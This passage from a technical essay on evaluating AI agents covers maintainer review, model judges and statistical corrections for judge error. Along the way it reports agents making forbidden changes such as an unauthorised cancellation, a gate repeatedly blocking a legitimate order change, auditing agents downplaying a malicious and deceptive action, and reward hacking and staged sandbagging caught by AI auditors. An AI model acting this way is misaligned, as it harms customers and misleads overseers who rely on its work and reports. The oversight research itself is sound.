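The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but bias alone probably doesn't explain the rejections. AI reviewers that saw drafts during the work raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own reviewing process never recommended acceptance. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail at such research, and the grading took days of expert time.

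For a change to software, the natural owner's verdict is whether the project's maintainers would merge it. In a study from March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. After allowing for inconsistency in the reviews, METR found that the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to the change not fixing the problem.

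METR made a large allowance for inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% would score 50%. This assumes that the maintainers were as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one. Some of the rejections may reflect standards that have risen since the original merge, and the maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated checks. To make up for the missing checks, METR told them that the changes had passed tests, which breaks the rule about hiding automated verdicts. If this had any effect, it probably made the reviews more lenient.

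A maintainer cannot review every change that every new model writes, so the coding company Cognition has maintainers write down their standard once (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). For each task, a maintainer lists "blockers", which a change must meet to be merged, and lesser criteria such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets. Tests and a language model apply the criteria, so people set the standard but do not see each result.

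In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so a test that checked only the output would have passed it. But a later change to the function would affect only the first line, so the maintainer had made this a blocker.

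Such criteria come close to a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests required details that were not in the task description. FrontierCode's requirements are supposed to differ in that a competent contributor could infer them from the instructions and the existing code. To check this, each task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and sees whether it passes. The author also writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and tries to get it to pass.

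Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps this method and has 43% more blockers. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found edge cases that the original overlooked. The standard is therefore stricter in places than the maintainers' everyday practice. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at the benchmark's launch in October, received a weighted score of 45.5%, which does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of its changes.

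### Limits of human labels

A vague policy limits what any adjudication procedure can settle. If a shop's policy says only "verify the customer's identity", one annotator may accept a name and postcode while another expects an order number as well. This may partly explain why Im's two annotators agreed so poorly on policy compliance. A third annotator's casting vote produces a label but doesn't make the policy any clearer, so the evaluators have to clarify it or leave the episode undetermined.

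Kappa can drop steeply when almost all episodes have the same label. Suppose two annotators label 100 episodes and each marks three as failures, but only one episode is on both lists. They agree on 96% of the episodes, yet kappa is only 0.31. With the same 96% agreement and an even split between passes and failures, it would be 0.92. The low figure partly reflects real disagreement, because the two agreed on just one of the five episodes that either of them marked as a failure. If both pass everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Evaluators can avoid the problem by adding more failed episodes to the labelling sample and publishing the full table of counts.

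An agent's report can also mislead an annotator who has little time. The papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study presented weak negative results as substantive findings, in prose so dense that the graders had trouble telling what mattered. Experts with months of experience on the same question recognized this, but an annotator on their fortieth episode of the day might not. It helps if annotators label the end state before they read the agent's account of it. Evaluators can check for fatigue by shuffling the episodes and repeating a few.

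This work takes a lot of time. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode, or over 6,000 hours in total, before any model took the test. Most teams have people check only a sample. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran 1,050 attempts at physics research tasks and had a language model grade each attempt on 20 criteria. Five physicists reviewed 200 of the model's judgements, about 1% of the total. They agreed with 81.8% of the judgements they reviewed, but with only 75.9% of those that bore directly on whether the agent had answered the research question.

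## Adjudication by a separate model

People can read only a small share of the episodes that agents produce, so evaluators often have a language model judge the rest. Im spent only about $100 to generate 2,160 customer-service episodes and have a small model judge each one twice. A model can also judge qualities that nobody has written code to check, such as whether a guide has become tidier. How far its judgments can be trusted depends heavily on the model and the evidence it receives.

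### What the judge reads and returns

In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator puts the record of an episode into a prompt, adds instructions and asks for a verdict. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the record, $C$ is everything else in the prompt (a rubric, the shop's policy, perhaps a reference answer), and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The judge has only $x$, $C$ and what it learned in training.

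The verdict can be a pass or fail, a score, a written critique, or a preference between two attempts. A preference doesn't show whether an episode succeeded, because both attempts may have failed. With a rubric, the judge marks each criterion separately, so a reader can see where an episode lost marks.

Even a simple judge requires many small design choices. Im's main judge was gpt-4.1-mini. Its prompt included the customer's reason for making contact and the conversation, with tool calls and results, but neither the policy nor the correct answer. Im's program cut each tool result to 600 characters and, if the whole transcript ran past 12,000 characters, kept only the beginning and the end. Im ran the judge twice on each episode and counted a split decision as a pass. That rule favours passing, but splits were rare (about 2%), and counting them as failures changed the judge's agreement with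 people by at most 0.018.

Cutting the record can remove the fact that decides the case. Im also used gpt-4.1-mini as a *gate*, which checks a proposed change to the database before the agent makes it. The gate saw only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one retail episode it rejected a legitimate order change five times, objecting from the second time on that nothing in the conversation confirmed the order's status. The status was at character 950 of the tool result. The program then blocked the change, so the customer did not get it. Without gates, agents made changes that the task did not call for in 11.1% of episodes, and adding the full set of gates did not reduce this significantly. Im traced only a few episodes in detail, so it is unclear how much the missing text contributed to this result.

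### Judges that gather evidence

Some facts are missing from the record however much of it the judge reads. If an agent writes "Refund issued" and the log of its tool calls is incomplete, only the payment ledger can show whether the money moved. A judge with tools can query the ledger. The survey by You and colleagues calls such a system an *agent-as-a-judge* and describes it as a loop:

$$q_t \sim \pi(E_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = u(E_t, q_t, r_t), \qquad \hat{y} = g(E_T)$$

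Here $E_t$ is what the judge has established by step $t$. Its policy $\pi$ picks the next check $q_t$, running the check returns a result $r_t$, and $u$ adds that result to $E_t$. After $T$ steps, $g$ turns the accumulated evidence into a verdict. For the refund, $E_0$ is the request and the trajectory, $q_0$ is a search of the ledger for order 1042, and an empty result leads to "not achieved". The checks may be fixed in advance or depend on what the judge finds. Asking three models for an overall score and taking a vote does not count, because none of them obtains new evidence or works from another's findings.

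The best evidence on what tools add comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 30 recent preprints and measured how many each reviewing system found. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 with the same long instructions both as a single call that read the paper and inside the coding agent Claude Code, where it could run programs and fetch other papers. On the 15 astrophysics papers, tools raised the share of numerical errors found from 79% to 91%, and of mathematical errors from 55% to 71%. For general errors, such as a method that does not match the reported results, the share was 58% without tools and 56% with them. The samples are small, with margins of 8 to 18 points on these figures, but it makes sense that tools help when there is something to compute.

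Looking up papers helps only if the model has not already learned their contents. Skepthical, a reviewing system from the same researchers, always retrieves the papers behind key claims. It found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. On machine-learning papers it found 53%, while three systems that were not required to retrieve papers found 58% to 60%. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned that literature better.

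You et al. also compared five agentic judges with three ordinary reasoning models on standard tests of judges. On JudgeBench, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary model 67.7%. On RM-Bench, one agentic judge beat all three ordinary models and the other four scored below them. In these tests, judges choose the better of two fixed responses, so there is often nothing outside the prompt to look up. The judges also run on different underlying models. The results are therefore little evidence of how well either kind of judge would assess agents that change databases.

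Tools also give a judge new ways to fail. It may check the wrong claim, misread a result, or follow instructions hidden in a web page. If it can write to the database, it may alter the end state it is supposed to assess, so read-only access to a saved copy is safer.

### Four evaluators on the same episodes

Im's study tests judges that only read. Two agents, one running on gpt-4.1 and one on gpt-4.1-mini, attempted 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench. Each made three attempts at every task without gates and three under each of three gate designs, which gives 2,160 episodes. Four evaluators scored all of them:

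- *native scoring*, the benchmark's own comparison of the database and the required actions with a gold standard
- the gpt-4.1-mini judge
- the same judge with the policy document added to its prompt
- the *boundary evaluator*, Im's name for the simple rule behind the four labels described earlier, which asks only whether the task called for a change and whether one took place.

The judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. It passed about 96% of all episodes, and a judge that passes almost everything can easily be consistent. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that native scoring passed. Passing every episode unread would have agreed with native scoring 53.4% of the time, and the judge's kappa against native scoring was about 0.07.

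Native scoring can be wrong, so Im also compared the evaluators with the labels two people had given the 120 episodes, weighted to represent the full set. The annotators agreed most on whether the agent handled the task correctly, with a first-round kappa of 0.686. They agreed least on policy compliance, where kappa stayed at about 0.3 even after a meeting to clarify the criteria and a second round of labels. Comparisons on policy compliance therefore mean little, and no evaluator did better on it than answering "compliant" every time.

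On task correctness, native scoring agreed with the people 82% of the time, the boundary evaluator 77%, the judge with the policy 62%, and the judge without it 58%. Passing everything would have agreed with them 57% of the time. Nearly all of the judge's errors were false passes.

In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent changed the data when the task called for no change, and the annotators confirmed that this was wrong. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. In a typical case, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. Confident closing messages mislead judges in other settings too. Im then repeated the test with complete transcripts and two stronger models.

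| Evaluator | Agreement with people on task correctness | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.604 | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with policy | 0.615 | 11 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.617 | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with policy | 0.615 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0.580 | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0.766 | 0 | 2 |
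| Native scoring | 0.818 | 0 | 9 |

Neither the complete transcripts nor the move to gpt-4.1 made much difference. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, was clearly better but still passed six of the 11. With the policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators had judged correct on every question. A team that replaced gpt-4.1-mini with Sol would see its agents' pass rate fall even if the agents had not changed.

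Im does not establish why the policy made Sol so strict. The annotators may have agreed to judge compliance by how things stood at the end, and to excuse mistakes that the agent had corrected. A judge that applied every clause to every message would fail many of those episodes. Some of the 40 may also contain real breaches that the annotators missed, since they agreed so poorly on compliance.

The boundary evaluator's perfect score on the 11 episodes follows from how Im selected them. Each contained a change that the benchmark's answer key did not expect, which is what the boundary evaluator detects, so it could not have missed any. A fairer comparison uses all 53 episodes in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the data. Of these, native scoring caught 40, Sol without the policy caught 34, and the boundary evaluator caught 24. Most of the episodes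 the boundary evaluator missed involved a change that the task called for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The boundary evaluator also needs someone to specify, for each type of request, whether a change should follow.

The study has other weaknesses. The judge that scored all 2,160 episodes was a small model from April 2025, and stronger judges were run only on the 120 labelled episodes. All the judges and agents came from OpenAI, so some self-preference is possible. Im was one of the two annotators, although neither saw any evaluator's verdict while labelling. When Im recalculated the results using only the labels on which the two had independently agreed, the evaluators ranked in the same order on everything except policy compliance.

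### Where judges have done better

An early large test gave less one-sided results. In AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025), experts labelled 1,302 trajectories of web agents for success, side effects and repetition. The researchers compared 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks with those labels. According to Im, the rule-based checks under-reported success, so code was not a safe reference there either. However, because the web tasks had no policy document, the test could not show whether judges would notice a forbidden change.

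For software, one promising method has a model study the project before anyone judges the work. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics*, gave an agent the description of a problem and access to the code. The agent searched the files and then wrote a weighted list of criteria covering four matters:

- whether a fix changes the right files and no more
- whether it meets the stated requirements
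- whether it avoids shortcuts such as disabling tests
- whether it should run correctly.

A separate model then marked each proposed fix as passing or failing each rubric criterion, without running any code. Writing the rubric takes a strong model, but a small model can apply it almost as well as a large one, so the strong model is needed only once per problem.

The researchers tried this on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with 16 proposed fixes per problem from each of two coding models. The rubric scores predicted whether a fix would pass the benchmark's tests with an AUROC of 0.886. Using the rubrics to pick the best of the 16 fixes yielded one that passed the tests for 54.2% of problems with one coding model and 40.6% with the other, at least 3.5 percentage points better than any alternative they tried. When the same model wrote the rubrics without access to the code, the success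 rate fell by 4.0 points for one coding model and 1.4 for the other.

An AUROC of 0.886 is far better than the 0.65 that Im cites as the best result on tau2-bench, but the two tasks differ. Both coding models were small, and their failures were often obvious, such as edits to the wrong files. The reference was also a set of tests with known faults. Among fixes that passed the tests but got a low rubric score, the researchers found that the rubric had raised a substantive problem in 54%, such as a fix that hid a bug's symptom and left its cause. In the other 46%, the objection was of little use, for example because the rubric demanded one particular solution. The rubrics therefore add information that the tests lack, but a team that rejected every fix with a low score would also reject many sound fixes.

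Models have become much better at finding errors in research papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, had used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of government policies, too many to check by hand. To find out which models could check them, they created CRED, a classification of research errors, and measured *recall*, the share of known errors that a model detects. The first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, found 99%. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

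The 99% recall applies to papers with a single known error, and recall was lower when a paper contained more than one. The models' confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to show which papers could safely go without human review. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured how many of the reported errors were genuine, but for an earlier model than the one that reached 99%.

### Why planted errors may be easier to find

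Researchers plant errors to get a known answer. An error provides one only if it is definite and confined to a particular place, and many real faults are neither. Changing one number in a sound paper usually makes it contradict the rest of the paper. An author who misunderstood the method from the start may write a paper that is wrong throughout but consistent.

Difficulty also depends on who plants the errors and how. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The models immediately found nearly all the errors in the first version, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. In the final version, the best single system, GPT-5.5, found 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures, and no model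 flagged its absence. Because a missing step leaves nothing to read, a judge of agents has the same difficulty with a skipped identity check.

Litvak also spread the errors evenly across categories, and points out that nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. If models are worst at the most common errors, their recall will be lower on real papers than on the benchmark. Zubeldia and colleagues graded their planted errors by severity. In a subtle numerical error, a figure might differ between the abstract and the body in the second decimal place, while in a blatant one, percentages might add up to more than 100. Almost every system found more of the blatant errors, so a benchmark's headline figure depends partly on how many of each it contains.

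Measuring recall alone can also overrate a judge that objects to everything. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody checked whether the several hundred that matched no planted error were valid. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested for false alarms on copies without planted errors and reports rates below 10% for most systems.

A test on scientific code gave a much worse result. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system in which one model reviews code changes written by another. Its developers planted 65 defects and added 69 sound changes as controls. Of the 47 defects that reached review, the reviewing models caught between 31 and 46. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes. The developers chose it anyway, which is reasonable if a missed defect could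 spoil a published result and an unnecessary rejection only means another round of work. Sol was similarly strict with the policy in Im's study. Its 99% recall on economics papers is therefore hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate on the same task.

### Reading the logs of an incident

Investigators of an incident do not know in advance what they will find, so they cannot give the judge a list of errors. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concerns a security incident involving OpenAI's agents. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material and select a few passages for people to inspect. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow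 and often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could and had to rely on the agents for the rest.

They found some of the agents' errors only after a long time. An agent preparing a chart had missed a large amount of data, and another had reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One write-up failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive, yet a second agent reviewing it suggested that the first had made the action sound too serious. Both ran on the same model, so the second may have repeated the first one's bias.

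GPT-5.6 Sol was also among the models under investigation. METR found no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed any. The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. However, they did not have enough time and considered a similar investigation without AI completely infeasible.

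METR's account describes errors but gives no error rate. Hall and Thompson (2026) measured error rates in October, in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. They had several models look for misbehaviour in an earlier METR collection of agent transcripts that people had already labelled. At a threshold where an auditor wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent transcripts, the strongest models caught nearly all the *reward hacking* (cheating to get a better score) and around 80% of the *sandbagging* (deliberately hiding an ability). Most of the sandbagging was staged, typically by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting that instruction from its recorded reasoning, so real sandbagging may be harder to spot. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts when given METR's original prompt.

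When misbehaviour is rare, a false-alarm rate of 5% can make most flags wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 episodes involve sandbagging. An auditor with these error rates would flag 80 of them along with 495 innocent episodes, so only about one flag in seven would be right, and it would miss 20 cases. Lowering the threshold would catch some of those 20 but cause more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable where an organisation has to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. That estimate needs to be corrected for the auditor's errors, because the 575 flags in this example are almost six times the true number of cases.

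## Combining and correcting imperfect verdicts

Evaluators who know how often a judge makes each kind of error can correct the success rate it reports, but seldom its verdict on a single episode. Suppose a judge passes 780 of 1,000 episodes, and its error rates imply that about 124 of those passes are false. The evaluators can adjust the total, but they don't know which passes are false. Any one pass has about an 84% chance of being a real success, which is too low to justify telling a particular customer that the refund went through.

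### Correcting a pass rate

Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $p$ the judge's pass rate, $s$ its sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. The judge passes a share $s$ of the successes and wrongly passes a share $1-c$ of the failures, so

$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-c) = \theta(s+c-1) + (1-c)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

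$$\theta = \frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

If an adjudicator with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 passes 780 of 1,000 outcomes, the true success rate is 0.38/0.55, or about 0.69. As a check, 691 successes would produce 656 passes and 309 failures would produce 124, for a total of 780.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below $(1-c)/(2-s-c)$ and too low when it is above. For this judge the threshold is 0.89, so the raw pass rate is too high for any agent whose true rate is below 0.89.

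The denominator, $s+c-1$, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes failures as often as successes. Because the correction divides by J, a low J magnifies errors in the other numbers. Im's gpt-4.1-mini judge, with a sensitivity of about 0.97 and a specificity of about 0.08, has a J of about 0.05. An error of one percentage point in its pass rate would move the corrected rate by about 20 points.

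The formula can even give an impossible result. If the judge in the example passed only 38% of a batch, the estimated success rate would be −4%. A judge with a specificity of 0.60 should pass about 40% of episodes even when all of them are failures, so a negative estimate is due either to chance or to error rates that are wrong for the batch.

### How much the labelled sample can support

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from episodes that people have labelled. Say that people label another 200 episodes, chosen at random from the same source as the 1,000, and the judge scores them too:

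| | People: success | People: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 131 | 25 |
| Judge: fail | 7 | 37 |
| Total | 138 | 62 |

The sensitivity is 131/138, or about 0.95, and the specificity is 37/62, or about 0.60. The specificity is rather uncertain because it rests on only 62 failures. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

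Here $n$ is the number of episodes that only the judge scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. In the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.79. Lee and colleagues also make a small-sample adjustment, which hardly changes it. An interval computed as if the judge's verdicts were all correct runs from 0.75 to 0.81, which excludes 0.69. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of episodes, the corrected interval would narrow only to 0.61 to 0.77, because all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels.

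People judged 138 of the 200 labelled episodes successful, which by itself gives an estimate of 0.69, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.75. This interval is narrower than the corrected judge's, so the team would have done better to ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worth using. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, even in the most favourable case, where half the episodes succeed. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

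### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the labels only to learn the judge's error rates and ignores the fact that 69% of the labelled episodes succeeded. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, uses that information as well. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many cheap predictions. To estimate a success rate:

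1. Take the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled episodes, here 0.78.
2. On the labelled episodes, subtract the judge's verdict from the human one, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The 7 false fails give +1 each, the 25 false passes give −1 each, and the rest give 0. The average gap is (7 − 25)/200 = −0.09.
3. Add the two: 0.78 − 0.09 = 0.69.

In symbols, with $N$ unlabelled episodes, $n$ labelled ones, judge verdicts $f$ and human labels $Y$:

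$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j - f(X_j)\bigr)$$

The margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2_{Y-f}/n + \sigma^2_f/N}$, where $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$ is the variance of the gap and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the judge's verdicts. A bad judge doesn't bias the estimate, but it makes the gap more variable and can leave a wider interval than the labels alone would give. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) addresses this by adding a weight $\lambda$ for the judge. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the human labels, at $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PPI, and the method picks the value that minimises the variance. In the example, that value is about 0.57.

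| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 0.78 | ±0.026 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.69 | ±0.096 |
| Human labels alone | 0.69 | ±0.064 |
| PPI | 0.69 | ±0.060 |
| PPI++ | 0.69 | ±0.053 |

The order of the corrected methods reflects a general result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that for pass-or-fail verdicts PPI++ is as precise as any method can be with the same data.

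The gain over human labels alone is still modest. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses it as the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

In this formula, $N$ is the total number of episodes, labelled or not, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.37, so the 200 labels are equivalent to about 290. Based on simulations, Arawjo advises aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and discarding the judge if it is below 0.2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof that, when the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

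One advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that the labelled episodes can have a different success rate from the new ones. Suppose the team reused labels from an easier batch in which 90% of episodes succeeded. The judge's false passes and false fails would nearly cancel in that batch, leaving an average gap of +0.005, so PPI would give 0.785 for the new batch. Rogan-Gladen would still give 0.69, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both batches. They might differ, since failures in an easy batch may be easier to spot.

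### A judge that reverses a ranking

Comparing two agents is riskier than estimating one success rate, because the judge may be better at spotting one agent's failures than the other's. In this constructed case, each agent attempts 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 60 | 50 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Successes passed | 57 | 47.5 |
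| Failures passed | 8 | 30 |
| Observed pass rate | 65% | 77.5% |

Agent A's true success rate is 10 points higher than Agent B's, but its raw score is 12.5 points lower. This could happen because B ends its failed episodes with more convincing messages. Correcting each agent with its own error rates recovers the true rates of 60% for A and 50% for B. But if the team pools the labels from both agents, the estimated specificity is about 0.58, and the corrected rates are 43% for A and 67% for B. The pooled correction nearly doubles B's false lead, from 12.5 to 24 points, because with shared error rates the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1).

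*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

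Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right and put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, but its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, narrowly excluded the true gap. No correction gave a usable answer because the judge was so weak on one of the two models. This test used exam questions. Agents' trajectories give a judge more to misread, so assuming that error rates are more stable there would be unwise.

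One reason for such differences is that a judge tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge. They recommend measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and model. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J, and the difference between the two with a confidence interval. A difference near zero does not guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

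High agreement between the judge and people doesn't prevent this either. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which the two conditions were equally good. In one case the judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.81, which researchers often call "almost perfect", yet an ordinary significance test on its verdicts found a difference about 37% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. For scores on a rating scale, the risk was highest at agreement levels between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a consistent judge's verdicts have little random noise, so the test can detect a small bias and mistake it for a difference between the agents.

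### When the labels are at fault

PPI requires the labelled episodes to be a random sample of the ones the team wants to know about. Teams often label whatever is convenient, such as old episodes, short ones or ones that customers complained about. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, use data on house prices to show that every method they tried, including averaging the labels, is biased when the chance of having a label depends on the outcome. Collecting more labels in the same biased way narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias.

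The labelled episodes must also not be used to build the judge. If a team reads the judge's errors on the 200 episodes and rewrites the judge's prompt to fix them, the judge will look better on those episodes than on new ones, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo considers even informal adjustments like this cheating, and recommends tuning the judge on separate data and then labelling at least 30 random episodes per agent. Thirty is the minimum for the statistics to work properly. With 30 labels and a 69% success rate, the margin of error from the labels alone would be about 17 points.

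Error rates also go out of date when the judge changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) combines PPI with a fixed set of human-labelled items to detect this.

All these formulas treat the human labels as true. If the people in the example wrongly passed 10% of the failed episodes, PPI would converge on 0.72 instead of 0.69, and more labels would only make the team more confident in 0.72. PPI estimates the rate at which these annotators would pass the agent's work. If two annotators agree as poorly on a question as Im's did on policy compliance, that rate could change noticeably with a different pair.

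The problem is worse when the labels come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an evaluation of coding agents with 54 reference items. Experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The judge was from the same model family as the labelling model, so the two may share some errors. Shared errors never appear as disagreements, so they make the measured error rates too low, and the correction leaves them in the score.

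### Estimating error rates without a reference

Sometimes a team has several raters' verdicts on each episode but no reference dispositions. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979, which estimates the raters' error rates and the true statuses together:

1. Give each episode a provisional probability of success, such as the share of raters who passed it.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and calculate the overall success rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. An episode with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a success and 0.2 of a failure.
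3. Use those figures to recalculate each episode's probability of success.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the current estimate of the overall success rate, the new probability for episode $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\pi A_i}{\pi A_i + (1-\pi) B_i}$$

$A_i$ is the probability of the raters' verdicts if the episode succeeded. It is the product of $s_j$ for every rater $j$ who passed the episode and $1-s_j$ for every rater who failed it. $B_i$ is the probability of the same verdicts if the episode failed, and it is the product of $1-c_j$ for every pass and $c_j$ for every fail.

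For example, suppose the current success rate is 0.7. One careful rater has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, and two lenient raters each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.40. The careful rater fails an episode and the two lenient raters pass it. Then $\pi A_i$ = 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.028 and $(1-\pi)B_i$ = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.097, so the probability of success is about 0.23. A majority vote would pass the episode.

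The method calculates a probability for each episode by multiplying the raters' probabilities, which is valid only if the raters make errors independently. If the two lenient raters share a blind spot, they will make the same mistakes, and step 2 will overestimate their accuracy and underestimate the careful rater's. Each repetition can reinforce this, because the method estimates accuracy only from agreement between raters.

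Kohli tested the method on nine model judges. On one dataset it was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On a second dataset it was slightly better, by 89.5% to 88.7%, and on two others it made almost no difference.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Majority voting also depends on the judges' errors being independent, whether the judges are models or human annotators. If five judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when their errors are identical.

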